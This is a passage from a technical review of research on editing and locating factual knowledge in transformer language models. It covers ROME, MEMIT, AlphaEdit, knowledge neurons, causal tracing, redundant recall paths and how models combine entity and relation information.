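In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" are identical up to "Tower", so they produce the same key there in the edited layer, and the interference factor between the two facts is 1. Whenever the relation follows the subject, the edit applies to the subject rather than to a single triple, so it adds the vector for Rome whether the prompt is about the tower's city or its completion date.

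If the model still answers 1889, that is because later layers extract the date from the altered vector and do not use the rest. The search for $v$ helps only a little, since its penalty covers a single prompt, "Eiffel Tower is a". This can go wrong, as when Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. The model then wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, a larger model, still described it as a game after the same edit.

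Repeated edits to one subject interfere with each other for the same reason. After a second edit with the same key, the layer's output at that key is exactly the second value, $v_2$, so the first edit survives only to the extent that $v_2$ includes it. In ROME, updates to the tower's city and its height have to share one vector, whereas a database can make them in separate rows.

When the relation comes before the subject, as in "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower", attention can carry information about the relation into the state at "Tower", so the key may differ between relations.

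### How many keys can be free of one another

Different subjects could in principle have keys with an interference factor of 0. This happens exactly when the keys are perpendicular after whitening, which means multiplying them by $C^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in every direction. An $n$-dimensional space can contain at most $n$ mutually perpendicular vectors.

A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many inner dimensions as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 per layer. The CounterFact dataset alone has 20,391 subjects, so a layer of that size could not give each of them a fully independent key.

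Keys only need to be nearly perpendicular for an edit to one fact to have little effect on others. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 0.016 when $n$ is 4,096. The number of directions that can all stay within some small fixed overlap of one another grows exponentially with $n$. At an overlap of 0.016, an edit to the tower would shift the output for an unrelated subject by under 2% of the full amount, which would rarely change an answer. The limit of $n$ exactly perpendicular keys is therefore no reason by itself to expect much damage from a single edit.

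The reply is weaker for large numbers of edits, because small shifts add up. If the overlaps have random signs and the edits are similar in size, the total shift at an untouched key after $t$ edits is typically about $\sqrt{t/n}$ times the size of one edit. With $n = 4{,}096$ dimensions, 1,000 edits would produce a shift about half as large as a deliberate edit, and 4,096 edits would produce one just as large. Real keys are also not random, as Jordan and Bryant show.

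### Superposition measured in real models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured these overlaps by computing the interference factor for every pair of 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of 11 models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer of every model had nonzero factors between different subjects, which means that some subjects overlapped. Most factors were close to zero, but a minority were far from it.

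Hu and colleagues summarize the overlap between facts with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit near the centre and a few lie far out. Within each of three model families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size and fall in later layers. They take this to mean that facts overlap less in larger models and more in later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not.

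The measurements are good evidence that overlap is common, but weaker evidence of what causes it. Hu and colleagues suggest that models lack the capacity to keep facts apart, but 128 keys would easily fit into thousands of dimensions without overlapping. Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure because it does not depend on scale. Halving every overlap would halve the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged.

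In the first layer, the factor between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95 in four models and reached 1.00 in GPT-J, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this, their most striking example, to the close relation between the two, both native Russian speakers. But they found the same for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies. The names in each pair end in the same characters, and the key comes from the last token. Only one round of attention has brought in the earlier words by this point, so the keys may match mainly because the last tokens do. Editing methods usually change weights several layers deeper.

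### Why repeated edits fail

Editing one fact after another with ROME or MEMIT can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. To explain this, Hu and colleagues add up the shifts. After $n$ edits, the output for an original key $k_j$ has moved by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $p(k_i, k_j)$ is the interference factor between the $i$-th edited key and $k_j$, and $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before that edit. For a fact that an earlier edit installed, the sum covers only the edits that came later, so the oldest edits suffer most. The shift vanishes for certain only if every factor is zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason for the failure, and that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits until the model breaks down.

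The formula is exact for one layer's output, but it does not by itself imply that the total shift grows in proportion to the number of edits. Proportional growth requires the individual shifts to point mostly the same way. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits.

Superposition alone does not easily explain a result in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of editing Llama 3 8B Instruct. When MEMIT made one edit at a time, both the success of the edits and the model's general language ability had dropped sharply after about 2,000 edits. When all the edits were computed together in a single batch, the model still worked after 10,000. The subjects' keys overlap in both cases, so the way of computing the change must account for much of the difference. A batch calculation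 takes the overlaps into account and finds one change that suits all the edits, while an editor that does not account for its earlier edits keeps adding corrections on top of them.

Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to the growth of the weights. They prove an upper limit on the size of the edited matrix that rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, only logarithmically for methods that protect the keys of earlier edits, and not at all for batch editing. They also derive a rule for editing one fact at a time that gives the same matrix as a batch, provided the targets for each edit come from the original model. In their experiments, the weights grew fastest in the methods that failed earliest.

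Even when the weights stay stable, edits can miss paraphrases and change unrelated outputs. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B gave the edited answer for 91.3% of CounterFact facts after 10,000 edits, but for only 49.0% of paraphrases. It kept its original output on 8.8% of unrelated prompts, down from 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. These figures do not measure how much damage the first 1,000 edits had already done.

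### Editing in the null space

If interference comes from overlap with other keys, an editor can try to remove the overlap before writing, as *AlphaEdit* (2024) does. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to be protected. The null space is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. A change to $W$ that acts only on those directions maps every protected key to zero, so the layer's output for each one does not change.

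Liu and colleagues show that ROME and *AlphaEdit* are opposite extremes of a single objective. For edited keys $K$ with new values $V$, and protected keys $K_0$ with old values $V_0$, the editor looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\lambda_1\|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts must hold exactly, as in ROME. If $\lambda_2$ grows without limit instead, the old outputs must stay exactly the same, which confines the weight change to the null space.

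For a single edit, the simplest version replaces $C^{-1}k$ in the ROME formula with $Pk$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the null space. The interference factor becomes $k^\top P k' / k^\top P k$, which is 0 for every protected key. If the edited key is again $(1, 0)$ and the protected key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the only direction left is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The edit still works and the output for the protected key does not change, but an unprotected key at $(0.8, -0.6)$ now has a factor of $0.8/0.64 = 1.25$, compared with 0.8 if there were no protection and $C$ were the identity. Protecting some keys can therefore increase the damage to others, and the change has to be larger when the edited key is nearer to the protected ones. If the edited key is a linear combination of protected keys, $Pk$ is zero and no edit is possible.

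The method also needs directions that the protected keys don't use. ROME's formula requires $C$ to have an inverse, which it has exactly when the sampled keys use every direction. Protecting all of those keys would leave only the zero vector in the null space. In practice, an editor has to use directions that the protected keys use very little, so the protection is approximate. It covers new edits only if their keys are added to the protected set. Even with earlier edits protected, *AlphaEdit* failed after about 2,000 single edits in Liu and colleagues' test on Llama 3, though it did much better than MEMIT until then.

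No choice of null space can separate two facts that share a key. To keep the tower's completion date unchanged at this layer, the editor would have to protect the key at "Tower", but the edit has to change the layer's output for that same key.

Perfect protection would also prevent some changes that should happen. Suppose an editor changes the tower's location to Rome and protects the keys of every token in the question "Which landmarks are in Rome?" The edited layer then gives the same output as before on each of those tokens, and so does every later layer. The model's answer therefore cannot change, so if the answer left out the tower before the edit, it still will afterwards.

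## Searching for the place where a fact is stored

ROME's designers chose to edit a middle layer of GPT-2 XL based on an experiment. The algebra of rank-one edits would work the same way in any layer, so it doesn't establish whether the model stored the old fact in the layer they edited. That question bears on the claim that facts are stored separately. In 2021 and 2022, two groups reported evidence that facts have roughly identifiable locations. Later experiments have confirmed parts of their findings but weakened much of what people concluded from them.

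### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for individual neurons that store facts. A neuron's activation here is how strongly the input vector matches one key of an MLP layer. They searched a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT is a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it.

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation at the blank from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability $P$ of "Dublin" responded:

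$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

If the other neurons keep their normal values, the exact integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in the probability of "Dublin" when this neuron is set to zero.

They kept every neuron that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Some of these neurons would reflect wording or grammar rather than the fact, so they repeated the search on about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons found in at least 70% of them. They then raised or lowered that threshold until the facts in each relation averaged two to five neurons.

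Across 27,738 facts, the search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. The neurons were also more active on web passages containing both the subject and the object (0.485 on average) than on passages containing only the subject (0.019).

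Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing these neurons. They excluded any neuron shared by a tenth or more of the relation's facts. They then subtracted the old object's word vector from each remaining neuron's value vector and added eight times the new object's word vector. The new object became the top answer in 34.4% of cases, while the same operation on random neurons never succeeded.

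These neurons clearly matter to the answers, but the evidence that they store the facts is weaker. The figure of about four neurons per fact depends partly on the search settings. The 29% drop in the answer's probability mostly confirms that the selection worked, because the score picks neurons whose loss lowers that probability, and about 71% of it remains. If two facts about capitals typically share more than a quarter of their neurons, the shared neurons don't each hold a single fact. The web passages are more independent evidence, since the search did not use them.

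### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the hidden states that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. *Clean run*: record all hidden states while the model answers "Seattle".
2. *Corrupted run*: add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
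3. *Restored run*: keep the noise, but put one hidden state from the clean run back in its place and let the model carry on from there.

If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$, the indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only an MLP layer's output at that token, they recovered 6.6 points at the best layer, compared with 1.6 for attention.

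Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the subsequent MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then stopped helping, while states from higher layers helped almost as much as before. So the middle MLP layers contribute something the answer needs. They proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in the high layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. As a check, they ran ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits carried over best to paraphrases when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to the location found by tracing.

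Dai and colleagues found their neurons in the top layers, but they examined only the position of the blank, where the model outputs the answer. Tracing also found strong effects in the last layers at the final token, so the two searches may have found different stages of the same process.

Tracing does not identify a separate location for each fact. A hidden state at layer 15 includes everything the earlier layers added, so restoring it shows that information about the Space Needle has arrived by that layer, but the weights that supplied it may be in an earlier one. Meng and colleagues also averaged their results over many facts, which can show that a layer matters on average but not where a particular fact is stored. They conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

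The average picture has held up well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked tokens and let every token attend to the whole text. The early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token stood out again. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) now counts editing there among the mainstream approaches. Benz and colleagues even include a rough notion of location in the task itself. Their "locality" criterion, unlike the usual one, requires an edit to change only a small subset of the parameters.

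### Edits that work where tracing does not point

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layer that tracing identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

Hase et al. (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they corrupted the input, restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back. Then they edited the fact with ROME at nine different depths. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13,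 and at most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Some of this gap may come from a ceiling. ROME moved the probability of the new answer more than 96% of the way to certainty in every layer that they tried except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. The four extra tasks in the paper are therefore more convincing, because success varied more:

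- *Tracing reversal*: make the model give the answer that it gave under noise.
- *Fact erasure*: lower the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact amplification*: raise the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact forcing*: make the model give the true answer even though the subject is noised.

The tests used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Erasure is the most informative test of separate storage, since success in removing a fact should depend on where the fact is stored. Tracing did best on fact forcing, the task that most resembles it, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose one.

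Hase and colleagues offer the explanation that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since each layer adds to the same running vector, a large enough addition from one layer can override what others contributed. They were not fully satisfied with this explanation, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

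The result shows that successfully editing a fact at one location is poor evidence that the fact is stored there, which weakens the check that Meng and colleagues ran with ROME. Facts could still have specific locations. Hase and colleagues interpret tracing as showing where information is present while the model computes, and editing as showing where an intervention can change the outcome. They tested two models, neither larger than GPT-J, on short English prompts, so larger models could differ.

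### What the neurons respond to

A search for knowledge neurons returns a handful of neurons for each fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what the search returns when there is no fact to find. They ran it in BERT on 1,000 pairs of sentences that test grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

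The search again found a few neurons in the top layers, about as concentrated as those for facts. The same neuron appeared for every noun that Niu and colleagues paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". When they set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely and most singular words became more likely.

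The word "scattered" also became less likely. It can grammatically modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it mostly occurs with plurals, so Niu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the neurons reflect which words tend to appear together. Suppressing the neurons also had only a small effect on the model's choices, reducing the share of correct ones by at most 5.2 points across four sets of sentences.

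Causal tracing did no better on grammar, because the early site at the subject and the late site at the end of the prompt were no longer distinct. The two sites were also not distinct in many traces of individual facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, partly because edits behave like changes to phrases. After ROME changed a country's capital, the model produced the matching reversed statement in only 24% to 34% of cases.

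Their experiment on grammar makes the original argument for knowledge neurons much weaker. The search adjusts its cut-off until it returns a few neurons, so it will return a few for any regularity that the model handles consistently. Finding four for the capital of Ireland is therefore little evidence that the fact is stored as a separate item. Whether storing "patterns" means not storing knowledge depends on how one defines knowledge, and a pattern that linked only "Ireland" and "capital" to "Dublin" would still be a separately stored fact.

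The plural neuron is also relevant to the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, which covered only networks whose hidden units have no natural meaning. This neuron has a fairly clear meaning, but it stands for a grammatical category that many sentences share.

### When the address changes with the question

The original search assumed that all wordings of a fact use the same neurons, and it threw away those that did not recur. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how many do recur. For each fact they ran the search separately on every wording and computed a consistency score:

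$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

The phrases "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to much the same neurons for the fact that Suleiman I was a shah, but to different ones for the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor. Such inconsistency was common, and more so in the newer models. With a fixed cut-off, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B were inconsistent under all three versions of the search. Even the facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 had average consistency scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

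Chen and colleagues then set a fact's neurons to zero in Llama 3. For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons found for one wording hardly affected the model's answers to other wordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on other wordings scored 0.04, against 0.30 for consistent facts. Removing every neuron found for any of the wordings raised this score to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

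They conclude that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and call this query localization. They add that attention selects which neurons a query will use. When they weakened a query's strongest attention scores, the neurons found for that query became less active, while those found for other wordings hardly changed.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The three versions of the search all rely on adding up gradients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A noisy search would also produce low overlap, because it would select neurons near the cut-off for one wording but not for another.

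Chen and colleagues' own improvement also counts against the strictest reading of their claim. They chose neurons that scored high on average and varied little across wordings, and zeroed only those. Removal then carried over at 0.30 for inconsistent facts, unrelated answers scored 0.88, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So some neurons do seem to serve several wordings of the same fact, alongside many that serve only one. (Other researchers have looked for weights tied to a fact within one kind of task, or for neurons tied to a whole entity.)

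The place also seems to change when researchers start from the relation instead of the subject. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, reasoned that the subject and the relation belong to the same triple, so an edit through either should have the same result. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from both sides. These are the success rates for ROME:

| Model | Edit made through | Success on the subject's side | Success on the relation's side |
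|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Subject | 99.93% | 96.12% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.92% | 99.99% |
| GPT-J | Subject | 99.99% | 91.37% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 30.95% | 100.0% |

Edits through the relation had little effect on the subject's side. For GPT-2 XL, other editing methods scored between 22% and 25% on that side, close to the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured before any edit. If the scores are comparable, some of these edits had no effect on the subject's side.

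Wei and colleagues also traced 1,207 facts by adding noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. The effects now appeared in higher MLP layers and in middle-to-upper attention layers, from which they infer that models store entities and relations separately. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced relations too but identified the fifth MLP layer, so the two studies disagree about where relations are located.

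Both results can be explained more simply. A rank-one edit acts on the key it was built from, and "is located in" produces a different key from "Eiffel Tower", so the two edits would behave differently even if the model stored the tower's city in one place. Tracing finds where the model depends on the words that received the noise, so adding noise elsewhere in the sentence should give a different answer. The experiments therefore show that these methods don't reveal a single location for the triple, but they don't establish that the model stores its parts separately.

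### Several paths to the same answer

Tracing shows that restoring a state helps, but it doesn't show which layers the model could do without. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used two operations on the vectors at an entity's tokens to find the smallest set of layers that must process the entity's name before the model can state a given fact about it. For example, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They call such a set a minimal path, meaning that the model no longer answers correctly if any layer is removed from the set.

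*Lock* finds where the path ends. It copies the entity's vectors after some layer, unchanged, into all later layers, so that those layers can't process the name any further. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the model still outputs "German". For Merkel, this was layer 9.

*Isolate* tests which of the earlier layers matter. Hochman and colleagues first run the model on a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and save the vectors. Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. They feed Merkel's initial vectors straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. Every layer in between receives the vectors from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", those layers were not needed.

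The search for a path is greedy. From the initial vectors, it jumps to the highest layer that still gives the right answer, then repeats from that layer's output. With Merkel, a jump to layer 5 gave the wrong answer, "English", but a jump to layer 4 worked, and from there the search could jump to layer 8. The same search was run again without the requirement to finish by layer 9, to look for an alternative path.

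Hochman and colleagues did this for 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The path lengths below count the initial vectors as one step.

| Average or share of paths | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length of the path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
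| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer fails if only the path's final state is kept | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The main paths therefore end early and contain several layers. They skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of the facts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama.

Hochman and colleagues found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. In about a third of cases in each model, they could also join the early part of the main path to the late part of the alternative and still get the right answer.

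The last row of the table tests what the words after the name use from it. In that test, the layers up to the path's end received the Gates vectors, and the later layers received only the finished Merkel state. The model often failed to give the expected answer, so the words after the name must also use intermediate states, and in those cases no single vector held everything the model needed.

Some of these results depend on the method. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers a copy of an earlier Merkel state instead of the Gates vectors, path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. They also note that a greedy search misses some paths, so the true redundancy is probably greater. More importantly, they don't know whether the model normally uses the alternative paths or whether these are leftovers from training that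 appear only under the intervention.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, and that the common view that facts sit in particular MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments support this only in part. Each step in a path is a whole layer, including attention, and a layer can be necessary for reasons unrelated to the German language. For instance, some step has to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name, and every question about her would need that step. Hochman and colleagues accept that a layer on the path may retrieve the answer, prepare the vector for retrieval, or convert the result into a usable form. To separate these roles, they would have to compare paths for several facts about the same person. Their comparison of relations suggests some differences, such as shorter paths for continents than for headquarters, but the order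 was not stable between the two models.

They use the idea of a path to explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If an answer needs several successive changes to the entity's vectors, an edit can succeed by intervening in any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is plausible for the early layers, but they ran no edits to test it. It fits the later layers less well. In GPT-J, ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28, whereas the main paths in Llama and Qwen were usually complete within the first third of the network. Unless GPT-J is very different, an edit that late is more likely to override the finished answer than to change a necessary step, as Hase and colleagues suggested.

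### What redundancy means for changing one fact

Redundant paths make it harder to test whether a fact is stored separately. If a second path can supply "Paris", the model may still give that answer after a researcher disables the weights that normally supply it.

A fact stored in several places may still be separately editable. Suppose a town keeps two copies of its property register. A clerk who corrects the same line in both has changed one entry and nothing else. Replacing a fact may be even easier in a language model, because a strong enough edit toward "Rome" can override "Paris" without the editor having to find every source of "Paris". Erasing a fact is harder, because the editor has to remove every path that still leads to "Paris".

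Editing one fact without changing others is harder if the neurons involved are also used for other facts. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they zeroed the neurons for all the wordings of a fact at once. This affected the model's answers to more of the wordings, but it also changed unrelated answers and made the model worse at predicting text in general, so many of those neurons evidently had other functions.

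## How a model assembles an answer from entities and relations

Some researchers start with a fact and look for the weights that store it. Others start with a correct answer and trace how the model produces it, without changing the weights. Their results suggest that a model usually assembles the answer while it reads the prompt, by combining information about the entity with information about the relation. If so, the model may produce the triple without storing it in its weights.

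### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave the account that most later studies build on. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J. To find out when information reaches the last token of a prompt, they stopped that token from attending to chosen positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked attention across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

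Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

The hidden state at the subject's last token gathers many attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues used the model's final matrix to find the 50 words that scored highest for that state. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this token cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention layers cut it by less than 30%. When the subject comes first in the prompt, the model adds these attributes before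 it processes the relation.

In the last stage, attention picks out the attribute that fits the relation. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector at the last token whose top word was the final answer. MLP layers did this for 31.3%. In the subject's own state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 vocabulary entries, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute. In 30.2% of these cases, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Some heads held hundreds of such links. Editing only MLP weights does not change these links.

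The term "attributes" makes the first stage sound more clear-cut than it is. Reading a hidden state through the final matrix is only an approximation, especially in early layers. A word can also be associated with a subject without being a fact about it. For example, GPT-2's list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included Thailand and Bangkok.

### The relation takes effect before the entity

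Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order in which models process the relation and the entity by transplanting hidden states in four newer models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. He copied the state at the last token of a donor prompt into the same place in a second prompt. If the second prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor asks for the language of France, a successful transplant of the relation changes the answer from "Paris" to "French". If the donor asks for the capital of Japan, a successful transplant of the entity changes it to "Tokyo".

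In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, relation transplants first worked in at least 40% of cases at layer 10, and entity transplants at layer 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. With a stricter threshold of 50%, the gap shrank to four layers in one model, but the order never reversed.

Transplanting the state from a donor prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about France gives a sharper test, because the answer could become "French" or "Japanese". At the best middle layer, 79% to 86% of such transplants applied the donor's relation to the original entity, which gives "French" in this example, and at most 11% copied the donor's answer. The state at that layer contains the relation "language of" but little about Japan. In late layers, the transplants produced the donor's answer.

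In the early and middle layers, the entity's information was already available at its own token. Swapping the state there, from France to Japan, changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while swapping the last token's state almost never did. Only a few of Agarwal's eight prompt types concern facts, such as capitals, languages and chemical symbols. The rest ask for things like past tenses and plurals, so the mechanism may be a general way to apply an operation to a word.

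### Adding up partial answers

A model's hidden state is a running sum of its layers' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each attention head adds to the score of each possible next word. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) did this for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and also split each head's contribution by the token it came from. Some heads drew almost entirely on the subject, some almost entirely on the relation, and some on both. MLP layers also raised the scores of many answers of the right type.

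Suppose attention heads that attend to "The Eiffel Tower" add 2 points each to France, Paris and iron, and heads that attend to "is in the country of" add 2 points each to France, China and Sudan. France then has 4 points and each of the others has 2. The words come from an example by Chughtai and colleagues, but the points are invented. Neither set of heads holds the triple. The first links the tower to France without marking France as its country, and the second favours countries without regard to the tower.

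The subject heads add their attributes whatever the relation. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head raised the score of "basketball". A head in layer 17 supplied a country's currency and cities along with other facts, so disabling it would affect many triples at once. This evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. They also found signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

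Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation signal in ordinary sentences, using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to identify the relation from what each attention head added just before the model produced the object. With five examples per relation, the probes identified the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time. When the probes used only what the heads took from the first entity's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, still well above the 20% expected by chance, perhaps because the type of entity narrows the options.

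When the probes had to choose among 16 relations, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 67% and 72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for individual relations ranged from 39.8% for "part of" to 99.2% for "constellation". Relations that the probes identified less precisely tended to draw on more heads. So "constellation" seems to have a fairly distinct signal, unlike "part of". These scores only measure what a linear probe can read, though, and the model may select the right object from a signal that such a probe cannot separate.

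### Relations as maps

A relation might also work as a single operation that turns any suitable subject into its object. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to approximate each relation with one matrix and one constant vector:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, $o$ is the state from which the model reads its answer, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. $W$ is estimated by measuring how small changes in $s$ alter $o$ for a few example subjects and averaging the results. The approximation is faithful if it gives the same top word as the model, whether or not that word is true. It was faithful more often than guessing on most relations. For a company's chief executive, no linear method tested was faithful in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J could name the chief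 executives of 69 companies.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father 7.5%. To explain the difference, they ranked the words that an entity's state favours after the neutral prompt "is known for" and noted where the model's answer to the real question fell. The ranking uses no information about the relation, but the answer's position in it had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations.

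They conclude that a linear map works mainly when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent, which means that much of the computation happens in building that state. The correlation between prominence and the map's success held when they left out each type of entity in turn, but it does not show that prominence causes the map to work. The faithfulness figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each map's layer and scale on the same subjects that they scored. The figure for capitals rests on only 24 countries. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a map captures the relation. For people's universities, the model's first word was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a map can match without encoding where anyone studied.

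### A list and a factored store

Suppose a model knows 20 facts about each of 10,000 subjects, one for each of 20 relations. A list of triples needs 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 entries, and changing one entry changes one fact. A factored store keeps one vector per subject and one map per relation, and computes each fact by applying the map to the vector. It has only 10,020 parts, but it uses each part to compute many facts.

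| Part changed | Facts that may change |
|---|---|
| One entry in the list | 1 |
| One subject vector | 20 |
| One relation map | 10,000 |

The factored store takes less space than the list only when facts are related, as when a landmark's city determines its country. If the facts are unrelated and each answer could be any of 10,000 objects, one fact takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. Each subject vector then has to hold about 266 bits, and all the vectors together hold as much information as the list.

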